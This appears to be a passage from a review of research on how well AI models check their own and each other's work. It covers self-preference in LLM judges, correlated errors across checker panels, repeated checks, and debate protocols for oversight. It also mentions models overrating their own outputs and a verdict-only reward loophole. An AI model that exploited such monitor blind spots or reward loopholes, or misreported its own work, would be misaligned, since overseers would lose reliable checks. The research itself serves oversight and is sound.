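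Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges that vote for their own inferior answers do so because the answers are their own. They took cases where a judge had compared its own inferior answer with a better one, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, it isn't favouring itself. They reran the experiments of four earlier papers and found that votes for the substitutes accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On reading questions, for example, one small Qwen model voted for its own inferior answers 30% of the time and for the substitutes slightly more often. On open-ended requests, about half of a Gemma model's apparent self-preference remained after this comparison.

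A model is more likely to accept a wrong answer that is hard to rule out, even when it didn't write the answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model accepted 31% of wrong answers it hadn't written when they were hard to rule out, 11% when they were easy, and 2% when they had nothing to do with the question.

For someone who relies on the check, an error is equally harmful whether it gets through because the question was hard or because of favouritism, though the remedies differ. Hiding who wrote the answer can reduce favouritism, but it can't help a model that finds the wrong answer convincing.

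### Six models judging medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied self-checks in which the models weren't told who had written the answers. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five data sets. Each model then saw the image, the question and its answer again in a fresh conversation and judged whether the answer was correct. In this audit, called VeriMap, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average. The reported scores imply that they accepted about 81% of their right answers, so acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was correct.

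A high acceptance rate could simply mean that the models approve almost everything. To find out, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had produced, 20,394 in all. They then fitted a statistical model that allowed for three other influences:

- some judges are more lenient than others;
- some models' errors are more convincing to every judge;
- a judge may find a particular question hard, and so accept wrong answers to it from anyone.

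All six judges accepted their own errors more often than these influences predicted, so leniency alone could not be the reason. The odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had produced the error itself. For example, if a judge accepts 60% of other models' errors, its odds of acceptance are 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 2.32 gives an acceptance rate of 78% for its own errors, and multiplying them by 8.53 gives 93%.

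This still doesn't prove that the judge repeats the reasoning that led to the error. It might recognise something in its own phrasing and favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and found that the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. But that average depends heavily on one model, Gemma 4, which had a difference of 26 points. Without it, the average would be about 3 points, and for two of the six models the preference was stronger for right answers.

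Having the models solve the problem again without seeing their earlier answer gives better evidence of a repeated mistake. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Only about 8% of the new answers were correct. Comparing two independent attempts is a common way to check work, but here agreement mostly showed that the model was consistent.

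### Observing the detail that decides the matter

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy called MirageCheck, which replaces the general question "Is this answer right?" with a narrower one. Suppose a model has looked at a chest X-ray, answered "pneumonia" and accepted that answer. MirageCheck would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. **Contrast.** In a fresh conversation, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. Suppose it now says "collapsed lung". Without the image, it turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as whether the fine markings of the lung reach the chest wall on both sides.
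2. **Measure.** In another fresh conversation, the model sees the image and the neutral question but neither diagnosis. It records that the markings stop short on the right.
3. **Bind.** The model receives this record and the two diagnoses in random order, without learning which came first. It picks the one that the record supports. If that is "collapsed lung", the system withdraws its acceptance of "pneumonia".

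The second answer only helps to find a useful question and doesn't count as a vote. The model also commits to an observation before it can see which diagnosis that observation would support.

In the strongest alternative to MirageCheck that Jin and colleagues tried, the model described the relevant evidence in the image before receiving the proposed answer. That method accepted 59.4% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 44.8%, a difference of 14.6 percentage points, though their breakdown by data set gives a difference of 19.4 points. Part of MirageCheck's improvement came from rejecting more answers overall. Compared with the ordinary self-check, its acceptance rate was about 26 points lower for wrong answers, but also about 17 points lower for right ones.

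Greater strictness doesn't explain all of the improvement, however. On one data set, withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 55.3%, while MirageCheck raised it to 64.2%. The method takes a lot of compute, at about nine model calls per answer. It also has little evidence of an error when the second attempt makes the same mistake as the first, which may be why it still accepted so many wrong answers.

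Jin and colleagues had the models revise their answers over five rounds, using the verdict and explanation from each check as feedback. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the ordinary self-check and ended at 41.3% with MirageCheck, so the better check prevented the decline but barely improved accuracy.

MirageCheck re-examines only answers that the model has accepted, so it never tests an objection. Its steps could probably be adapted to test objections, with the advantage that the disputed point would already be known. If a critic objects that a report gives the wrong side of the body, a checker could ask a model which side the image shows, without showing it the report or the objection, and then compare its answer with both. Fixed rules could do the comparison, but the model might still misread the image.

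### From small medical models to agents that run commands

The 71% acceptance rate shouldn't be applied to other models or tasks. The six models are small, and Jin and colleagues chose medical images partly because self-checks do badly on them. In a sample comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on ordinary ones. The models also couldn't gather new evidence beyond looking at the same image again. The results are more useful as a warning that a model taking a fresh look can repeat its mistake, even when it isn't told who wrote the answer.

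A model that can run programs is in a better position to check its own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They identified the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state, and ran the official tests on it to compare the results with the agent's own verdict.

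The agents almost always checked their work. They passed 90.3% of the right solutions and detected 61.4% of the wrong ones. When an agent reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but when it found no error, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time. These last two figures differ so much because most first solutions were wrong. If 31 of 100 solutions are right, which roughly fits the reported rates, the agent passes about 28 right solutions and 27 wrong ones.

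Self-checking still helped. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the last, although the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. The checks brought in new information, probably because an agent can run a program and see it fail.

This suggests taking an agent's complaints about its own work seriously, but not treating a lack of complaints as strong evidence that the work is correct. The solution really was wrong in 92.7% of the cases where the agent complained, but that figure doesn't measure how often the agent identified the actual fault. Some repairs may have failed because the agent misdiagnosed the fault, but Luo and colleagues' figures don't distinguish these from cases where it understood the fault and couldn't fix it.

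### Training a model to judge its own answers

Developers may be able to train models out of accepting their own errors. DeepSeek's generator overrated its own proofs, so its developers made honest self-assessment part of the reward. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded only self-assessment. Three small Qwen models solved mathematics problems and judged whether their solutions were correct. They earned a reward when the judgement agreed with the answer key, whether or not the solution was right.

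The models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. Across six test sets, the smallest model averaged 21.7% accuracy when trained to judge and 20.2% when trained to solve, and the largest averaged 38.4% and 38.9%. The largest model also used only about a quarter as much text to reach its answers when trained to judge. The table shows how accurately each model judged solutions written by a different model.

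| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check solutions, but learning to check helps it solve. Results from the smaller models support this well. For the largest, training to solve produced nearly all the improvement in checking, so the difference may disappear in bigger models.

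They also tested whether the smallest model's verdicts on its own solutions were useful. They sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a plain majority vote with one that took the verdicts into account. Before the training, adding the verdicts lowered accuracy on one test set from 14.3% to 10.7%. After the training, adding them raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three test sets and made no difference on the fourth. The largest gain was on a contest with only 30 problems, so it amounts to one more problem solved.

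Luo and colleagues instead had a small model produce its own solution, then had a stronger model take over, check the work and repair any faults. They trained the small model only on the stronger model's part. This raised the share of tasks solved by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points, a gain 4.5 to 8.6 points larger than from imitating the stronger model's work from start to finish. Training on corrections to its own mistakes therefore seems to help a model more than training on examples of a stronger model checking itself. However, these gains are in tasks solved, so they could come from better repairs as well as better detection of errors.

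Neither method is likely to remove a model's most persistent errors. Chen and colleagues discarded every problem on which all of the model's sampled solutions were wrong, because it could learn little from such problems. That makes training more efficient, but it also excludes from the training data the mistakes a model makes every time, which a self-check is least likely to catch. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model to correct some of those mistakes, but the developers of the strongest model have no stronger one to use.

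Chen and colleagues' reward also depends only on the verdict, the same loophole DeepSeek found in its first critic. To see whether a model exploits it, researchers would have to score the reasons separately, as *When Verification Fails* (2026) does. In its self-checking experiment, GPT-4o-mini accepts or rejects its own solution. A stronger model then judges whether the verdict is right and, if GPT-4o-mini rejected the solution, whether its explanation identifies the real error.

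## Whether more checkers or different models remove shared errors

A model is least likely to catch the mistakes it makes every time, and training it on its own work does little to correct them. Developers therefore often add one or more checkers, preferably models from several companies, and trust a verdict when the checkers agree. This works only if the checkers make different mistakes. When they share a mistake, their agreement makes a bad objection look more trustworthy than a single verdict would.

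### How often two checkers make the same mistake

Suppose two checkers judge a set of invalid objections. The first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. Let FA (false agreement) be the share that both accept. If the checkers' errors are independent, FA is p₁p₂.

The error correlation, ρ, measures how far FA departs from that. It is the difference between FA and p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of the two checkers' errors. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so:

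ρ = (FA − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging gives:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies this to checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%.

| Error correlation | Invalid objections that both accept | Share of the better checker's errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The last row is the worst case, because the number of invalid objections that both checkers accept can't exceed the number the better one accepts alone. The correlation can't reach 1 here, since checkers with different error rates can't err on exactly the same items. Even at a moderate correlation of 0.3, both checkers accept five times as many invalid objections as a developer who assumed independence would expect.

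### Why changing the model family helps so little

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model whether claims from five data sets were true or false. Some models answer "yes" far more readily than others, so the researchers adjusted the cut-off for counting an answer as a yes. After this adjustment, on three of the data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. On a fourth, made up of simple statements such as comparisons of numbers, the figure was below 3%.

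They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of ordinary answers. Nearly all the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors.

Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the error correlation of one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

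The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. A developer who swaps in a less accurate model for variety could easily increase joint false acceptance.

Individual pairs differed much more than these averages, with joint false acceptance ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring a particular pair on the intended task is therefore a better way to choose than going by company name. The models in this experiment answered without extended reasoning and judged fixed claims rather than objections to a model's work, so the exact rates may not carry over.

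### Catching shared errors through contradictions

Measuring FA normally requires someone to label which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without labels. They give both checkers two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A checker that accepts both has made a mistake. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error, because each has accepted the same false claim.

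Suppose in 100 such pairs, both checkers accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those cases both also accept the true one. Their joint false acceptance rate is 10%, and the test detects 6% without labels. In the other 4 cases, both checkers accept the false claim, "larger", and reject the true one, "smaller". These answers are consistent, so without labels they look the same as agreement on the truth.

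For ordinary answers, after the researchers corrected for the habit of saying yes, the test revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data set. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The test finds little when checkers rarely contradict themselves, even if they share many errors.

The test could be adapted to objections by asking each checker separately whether "step 5 is circular" and whether "step 5 is not circular". This would expose checkers that agree with whatever they read, but it would miss two checkers that had misread step 5 in the same way, which is more worrying when the critic and the checker are similar models. The guarantee also fails if one claim isn't the negation of the other. For example, "the trial was large" and "the trial was small" could both be false of a medium-sized trial.

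### How many votes a panel is worth

A larger panel has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

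Kohli measured the panel's independence with a formula from survey statistics. The average of n equally variable votes with correlation ρ varies as much as the average of this many independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine of them are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. As the number of judges grows, this figure approaches 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes.

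The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

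Mixing families barely helped here either. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's value fell to 1.9 votes. Having seven judges instead of nine explains only part of that drop, since seven judges with the original correlation would be worth 2.1 votes. The best judges also tended to fail on the same items.

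A panel can be useful even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven model families with three prompts each to check labels on Amazon product data, such as whether a description supports the colour "silver". The 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 effective votes, but their majority did better than any single combination. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. This is the best evidence for mixing families, though the advantage is small. The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted a label as correct without review whenever the majority agreed with it.

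These results probably differ partly because the added models differed in quality. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested all 455 possible three-model panels from a pool of 15 that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On hard multiple-choice questions, a majority vote did 10 points worse on average than the panel's best member, because weaker models outvoted it. When Chen instead chose models of similar accuracy, three different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three attempts by the best model.

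### Errors that every model shares

A developer can't work out how often a whole panel of checkers fails together from pairwise correlations alone. For example, suppose three checkers are each wrong half the time, and there are four equally likely kinds of case. In one scenario, all three fail on the first kind, and a different single checker fails on each of the others. In another, none fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both scenarios, any two checkers fail together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three fail together in 25% of cases in the first scenario and never in the second.

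Chen therefore recommends directly measuring the joint failure rate β, the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. Across 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, β was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems. The measured pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%.

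The 5.2% figure comes from 17 problems out of 330. The best single model scored 83.6%, which is low for such models on this test, so faults in the automatic grading may account for some of the 17.

Another of Chen's results suggests that shared failure is more common when models have to produce an answer than when they choose one. At least one model answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions correctly in multiple-choice form. Without the options, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. Critics looking for faults also have to produce their answers, so a panel of them may well miss some faults entirely. A checker that only accepts or rejects an objection has an easier format, because even a guess is sometimes right.

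### Asking the same checker again

Developers can also run one checker several times and keep only what passes every time. This removes errors the checker accepts by chance, but not those it accepts reliably. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least four fifths of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

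*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models repeated checking mathematically, giving each wrong answer its own probability α of passing a check. An obvious slip might have an α of 0.05 and a subtle one 0.9. Early checks tend to remove the obvious slips, so the errors that reach later checks are mostly those with a high α, and each further check removes a smaller share of them.

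The next table starts with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers. On average, the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. For now, we assume that it accepts every right answer. Reliability is the share of accepted answers that are right.

| Checks passed | Wrong answers left, if checks are independent | Reliability | Wrong answers left, with correlation 0.3 | Reliability |
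|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 76.9% | 300 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 91.7% | 153 | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 97.4% | 95 | 91.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 99.8% | 49 | 95.3% |

The first check works equally well whether the verdicts are independent or correlated. When they are correlated, the second check misses about half of the errors that reach it, and the fifth misses about three quarters. After five checks, about 20 times as many wrong answers remain as would if the verdicts were independent.

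This example assumes that every error has some chance of failing a check. If the checker never catches a share s of the errors, and a share p of the answers start out right, reliability can't exceed:

p / (p + (1 − p)s)

If half the answers are right at the start and 5% of the errors escape every check, at most about 95% of the accepted answers (0.5 / 0.525) will be right, no matter how many checks the developer adds.

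More checks can reduce reliability if the checker also rejects good answers. In another of Han's examples, the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers and 67% of right ones on average, but few right answers pass nearly every check. Reliability peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty, because the later checks remove right answers faster than the remaining wrong ones. The same could happen to a set of objections if oddly worded valid ones keep failing while plausible false ones keep passing.

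Han has tested the model only on synthetic data, so the 95.3% figure follows from its assumptions and doesn't measure any real checker. Real errors do seem to repeat, however. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models the same mortgage questions with two different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to fail a question with the second set if it had failed it with the first. The models were answering questions, not checking answers, but a checker that works from the same understanding could repeat its errors just as consistently.

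Developers could estimate the correlation for their own systems from two verdicts on each of many wrong answers. The answers should come from the system's own generator, since a model can be especially lenient towards its own errors. Estimating the limit takes far more verdicts per answer, because an error that the checker accepts 97% of the time looks almost the same as one it always accepts. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error could hardly distinguish the two, while fifty could.

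### Whether stronger models fail more alike

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that models share more errors as they improve, so waiting for better models may not solve much of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used public results from multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer. When a model's answers served as the answer key for grading others, weaker models got inflated scores because shared mistakes counted as correct.

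Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They had to correct for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time both answer correctly on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure is:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

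Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are, using a measure that is 0 when models agree only as often as their accuracies imply. Among models from different developers, this similarity rose with accuracy. They also found that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy.

The trend might partly reflect which questions strong models still get wrong. They may fail mainly on questions where one wrong option is tempting, while weak models make scattered mistakes on easy questions. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause. Mistakes in the answer key could still contribute, since accurate models would all choose the same right answer and be marked wrong.

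Tests from 2026 give mixed results on whether more checkers or different models remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison probably overstates the problem for checkers, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

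*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the deviations of the two best models it tested, Claude and Gemini, but an average correlation of 0.90 among those of the weaker models. This is the opposite of the 2025 trend, but it comes from only 62 questions.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examines how well models judge whether an AI agent's work meets a written criterion, a task closer to checking objections. Strong models with similar overall scores made quite different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, sometimes overlooked missing steps in an agent's work but was strict about factual and formatting details in research reports. GPT-5.4 was more lenient with the reports and often accepted partial reasoning.

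Strong models may therefore share more errors when a question has one tempting wrong answer than when they apply a criterion that some interpret more strictly than others. If so, a panel of different models would be more useful for judging whether an objection fits a rubric than for judging whether a disputed fact is true. This needs to be measured before anyone relies on it, because the evidence on criteria comes from the researchers' own reading of the models' mistakes.

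### Using different evidence

Han advises developers whose checks are strongly correlated to stop adding checks and make the checker less like the generator. The checker could use a different model family, a different medium, or a different source of evidence, such as running a program. The experiments on model families only modestly support the first option. The argument for different evidence is stronger, because the new check doesn't have to be very accurate.

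Suppose a model wrongly accepts 20% of invalid objections. If a second model has the same error rate and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first model's, both models wrongly accept 8.8% of invalid objections. If the second model is replaced with a much cruder check that wrongly accepts 40% of them, but whose errors are independent of the first model's, the joint rate is 8%.

Some objections can't be settled without new evidence. A hundred models reading only the drug-trial reply have to guess whether the trial had a control group, and they may all make the same guess. One checker with the trial's report would be more useful.

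Model-generated evidence may not be independent either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined many programs that models wrote for the same tasks. Programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault, so a developer comparing their outputs would overestimate how much the programs differ. This is another reason to take a test's expected result from the task rather than from a model.

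Han's model supports using different evidence in theory, but Gorbett and colleagues, Kohli, and Chen all compared models with other models. Their results show the weakness of adding similar checkers more clearly than the benefit of using different evidence. For many objections, such as that a conclusion is too confident, there may be no further evidence to collect, and a person would have to judge instead.

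People can't review everything, so systems often send them only the cases on which models disagree, as Marro and colleagues did. Such a system could miss errors on which the models agree. In Kohli's study, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert review 400 labels that the panel had confirmed. The expert overturned 12, none of which were among the 100 unanimous labels.

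Reviewers can also start with the verdicts the checkers were least confident about. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both checkers accepted by how confident the checkers were. Of the tenth with the lowest confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% overall.

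## Whether checking a criticism is easier than finding the fault

Having a program, a second model or a person check an objection makes sense only if checking takes less work or less skill than finding the fault did. All three proposals assume this. A witness is useless if testing it is as hard as solving the problem, and DeepSeek's team built its meta-verifier expecting that confirming reported faults would be easier than finding them. If this assumption is wrong, a checker is no more likely to be right than the critic was, and a checker that puts in less work or has less skill is less likely to be right.

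### Why a fault can have a short proof

Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest round trip through 40 towns, and a model proposes one of 900 km. A critic that finds a trip of 880 km has proved the model wrong, and a program can confirm this by adding up 40 distances. Finding the shorter trip may have taken a long search, since there are about 10⁴⁶ possible trips. If the model's trip is the shortest, nobody knows a general way to prove it that is as quick to check, because the proof has to rule out all the others.

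Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, describes this pattern precisely. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in a reasonable time. "Is there a shorter trip?" is in NP because the shorter trip is the proof. A question belongs to coNP if every "no" has such a proof. Most researchers believe some questions in NP are not in coNP, though nobody has proved it.

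An objection can often come with a short proof because it only has to show one error, while an approval usually can't because it has to rule out every error. A sound check can therefore prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is right.

Some optimisation problems are exceptions because they have a "dual certificate", a set of numbers that proves no better solution exists, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *Variation in Verification* (2025). For these problems, a program can check an approval as easily as an objection.

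The gap in difficulty between checking an answer and generating one depends on how long the search takes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone with a checker can also generate an answer by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes. This is hopeless with 10⁴⁶ candidates, but with ten, finding the answer is only slightly harder than checking it.

### Debate as a way to check one step

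*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends the argument to tasks where only human judgement can say whether a step is right, such as drafting a contract. One model writes out all its reasoning, a second names a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. The second model may have to redo the whole task to find the bad step. If the reasoning takes T steps, an honest model on either side needs effort only slightly more than proportional to T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however large T is.

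The theorem has demanding assumptions. The first model must write out its reasoning in enough detail that people could check every step, given time, and both models must be able to predict what people would say about each step. When human judgements vary, the final answer also must not be too sensitive to them. A number K limits how far a small change in the judgements can shift the answer, and the number of human judgements needed grows with K². Even when K is 1, the protocol as written asks human raters to judge the disputed step millions of times, so the theorem shows how the number of judgements grows but doesn't give a practical number to collect. It also doesn't address what happens when people are consistently wrong about some steps.

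*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares the heavy burden of writing everything out to documenting a program so completely that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. If a model may instead summarise and expand only the disputed parts, it can break an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent can't find the false one, even when both can tell that one exists. The objection "one of these parts is wrong" is then true but has no short proof. The paper's remedy is to have the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true. The first model must then show that a particular estimate is too high or too low. Under this method, an argument with many doubtful parts loses, but so do some correct arguments that depend delicately on every part.

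Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that lying has to be harder than refuting a lie. In self-critique, the two sides are equally able because they are the same model. But a model that accepts its own errors isn't the truthful opponent that debate needs.

Their alternative drops the opponent and lets the judge check a random sample of the judgements behind an answer. This works only if a few wrong judgements can't change the result. If the answer stays right with up to 5% of them wrong, about 60 checks are enough, as in the audit of a learned checker. If the answer depends on 1,000 judgements and a single error can make it wrong, the judge has only a 6% chance of finding that error with 60 checks.

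### Stronger generators make less obvious errors

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, answer 2,347 mathematics problems and judge one another's answers without seeing the answer key. Nearly all the models were worse at rejecting wrong answers from stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

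The comparison covered only problems that every generator had answered wrong at least once, so the strong models' wrong answers don't simply come from harder problems. Errors in the answer key may explain a little of the drop, because an answer marked wrong is more likely to be right if it came from a strong model than from a weak one.

More capable checkers didn't always do better. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and on hard verbal reasoning questions, the checkers did worse than guessing. The checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. When they rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. A checker that works this way repeats the generator's work, so it loses any advantage checking has over solving.

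*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) used one cheap checker, GPT-4o mini, to judge answers to school mathematics problems from models of different sizes. The checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The rate did not clearly rise further at 32 billion. The comparison included problems that some of the models got right, so some of the increase may come from larger models failing only on harder problems.

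Here a stronger checker helped a great deal. On a set of harder problems answered by one 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers and GPT-4.1 about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, and only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues consider this too expensive, because each rejection in their system means paying a costly model for a new answer. GPT-4.1 still looks quite good as a checker, since it follows from these figures that it rejected about 15% of the right answers and that about four in five of its rejections were correct.

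The same study shows why developers shouldn't measure a system with its own checker. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model on corrections to answers that the checker, GPT-4o mini, had rejected, which made the model worse. Throughout the training, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong according to the checker, compared with 14% to 32% according to the answer key. This was a single training run, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

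In both studies the checker saw only a problem and an answer, so it had to find the fault itself. The results show that finding faults, which a critic must do, gets harder as generators improve. They are weaker evidence about whether checking a stated objection also gets harder. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, running the program on that input is equally easy whether a weak or a strong model wrote the program.

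### How much a stated objection helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic's objection helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The strong model solved programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. The same model then acted as critic and agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution and there was no critic.

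The table shows the results for five pairs of models. The two percentage columns are calculated from the study's counts of right and wrong verdicts. The last column gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that weights its performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

| Critic and judge | Task | Wrong solutions the critic approved | Objections aimed at right solutions | Change in judge's score |
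|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 22% | 3% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 51% | 8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 27% | 15% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 53% | 17% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 37% | 33% | −0.2 |

Critics objected to a correct solution in 0.8–1.7% of all puzzle cases and 3.0–10.7% of all programming cases. Critics approved most solutions, so these invented objections make up a larger share of the objections raised, which are all a checker receives. For the weakest critic, a third of objections were to correct solutions.

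Critics more often made the opposite mistake of approving a wrong solution, which happened in 7–20% of all cases. In 85–100% of the wrong approvals that the researchers had Claude Opus review, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing. In a puzzle, for example, it might check that the solution followed the proposer's rule but not that the rule fitted the example grids. Nobody compared Opus's labels with a person's, so these percentages are rough.

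Debate helped the judge in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was little or no better than the unaided judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

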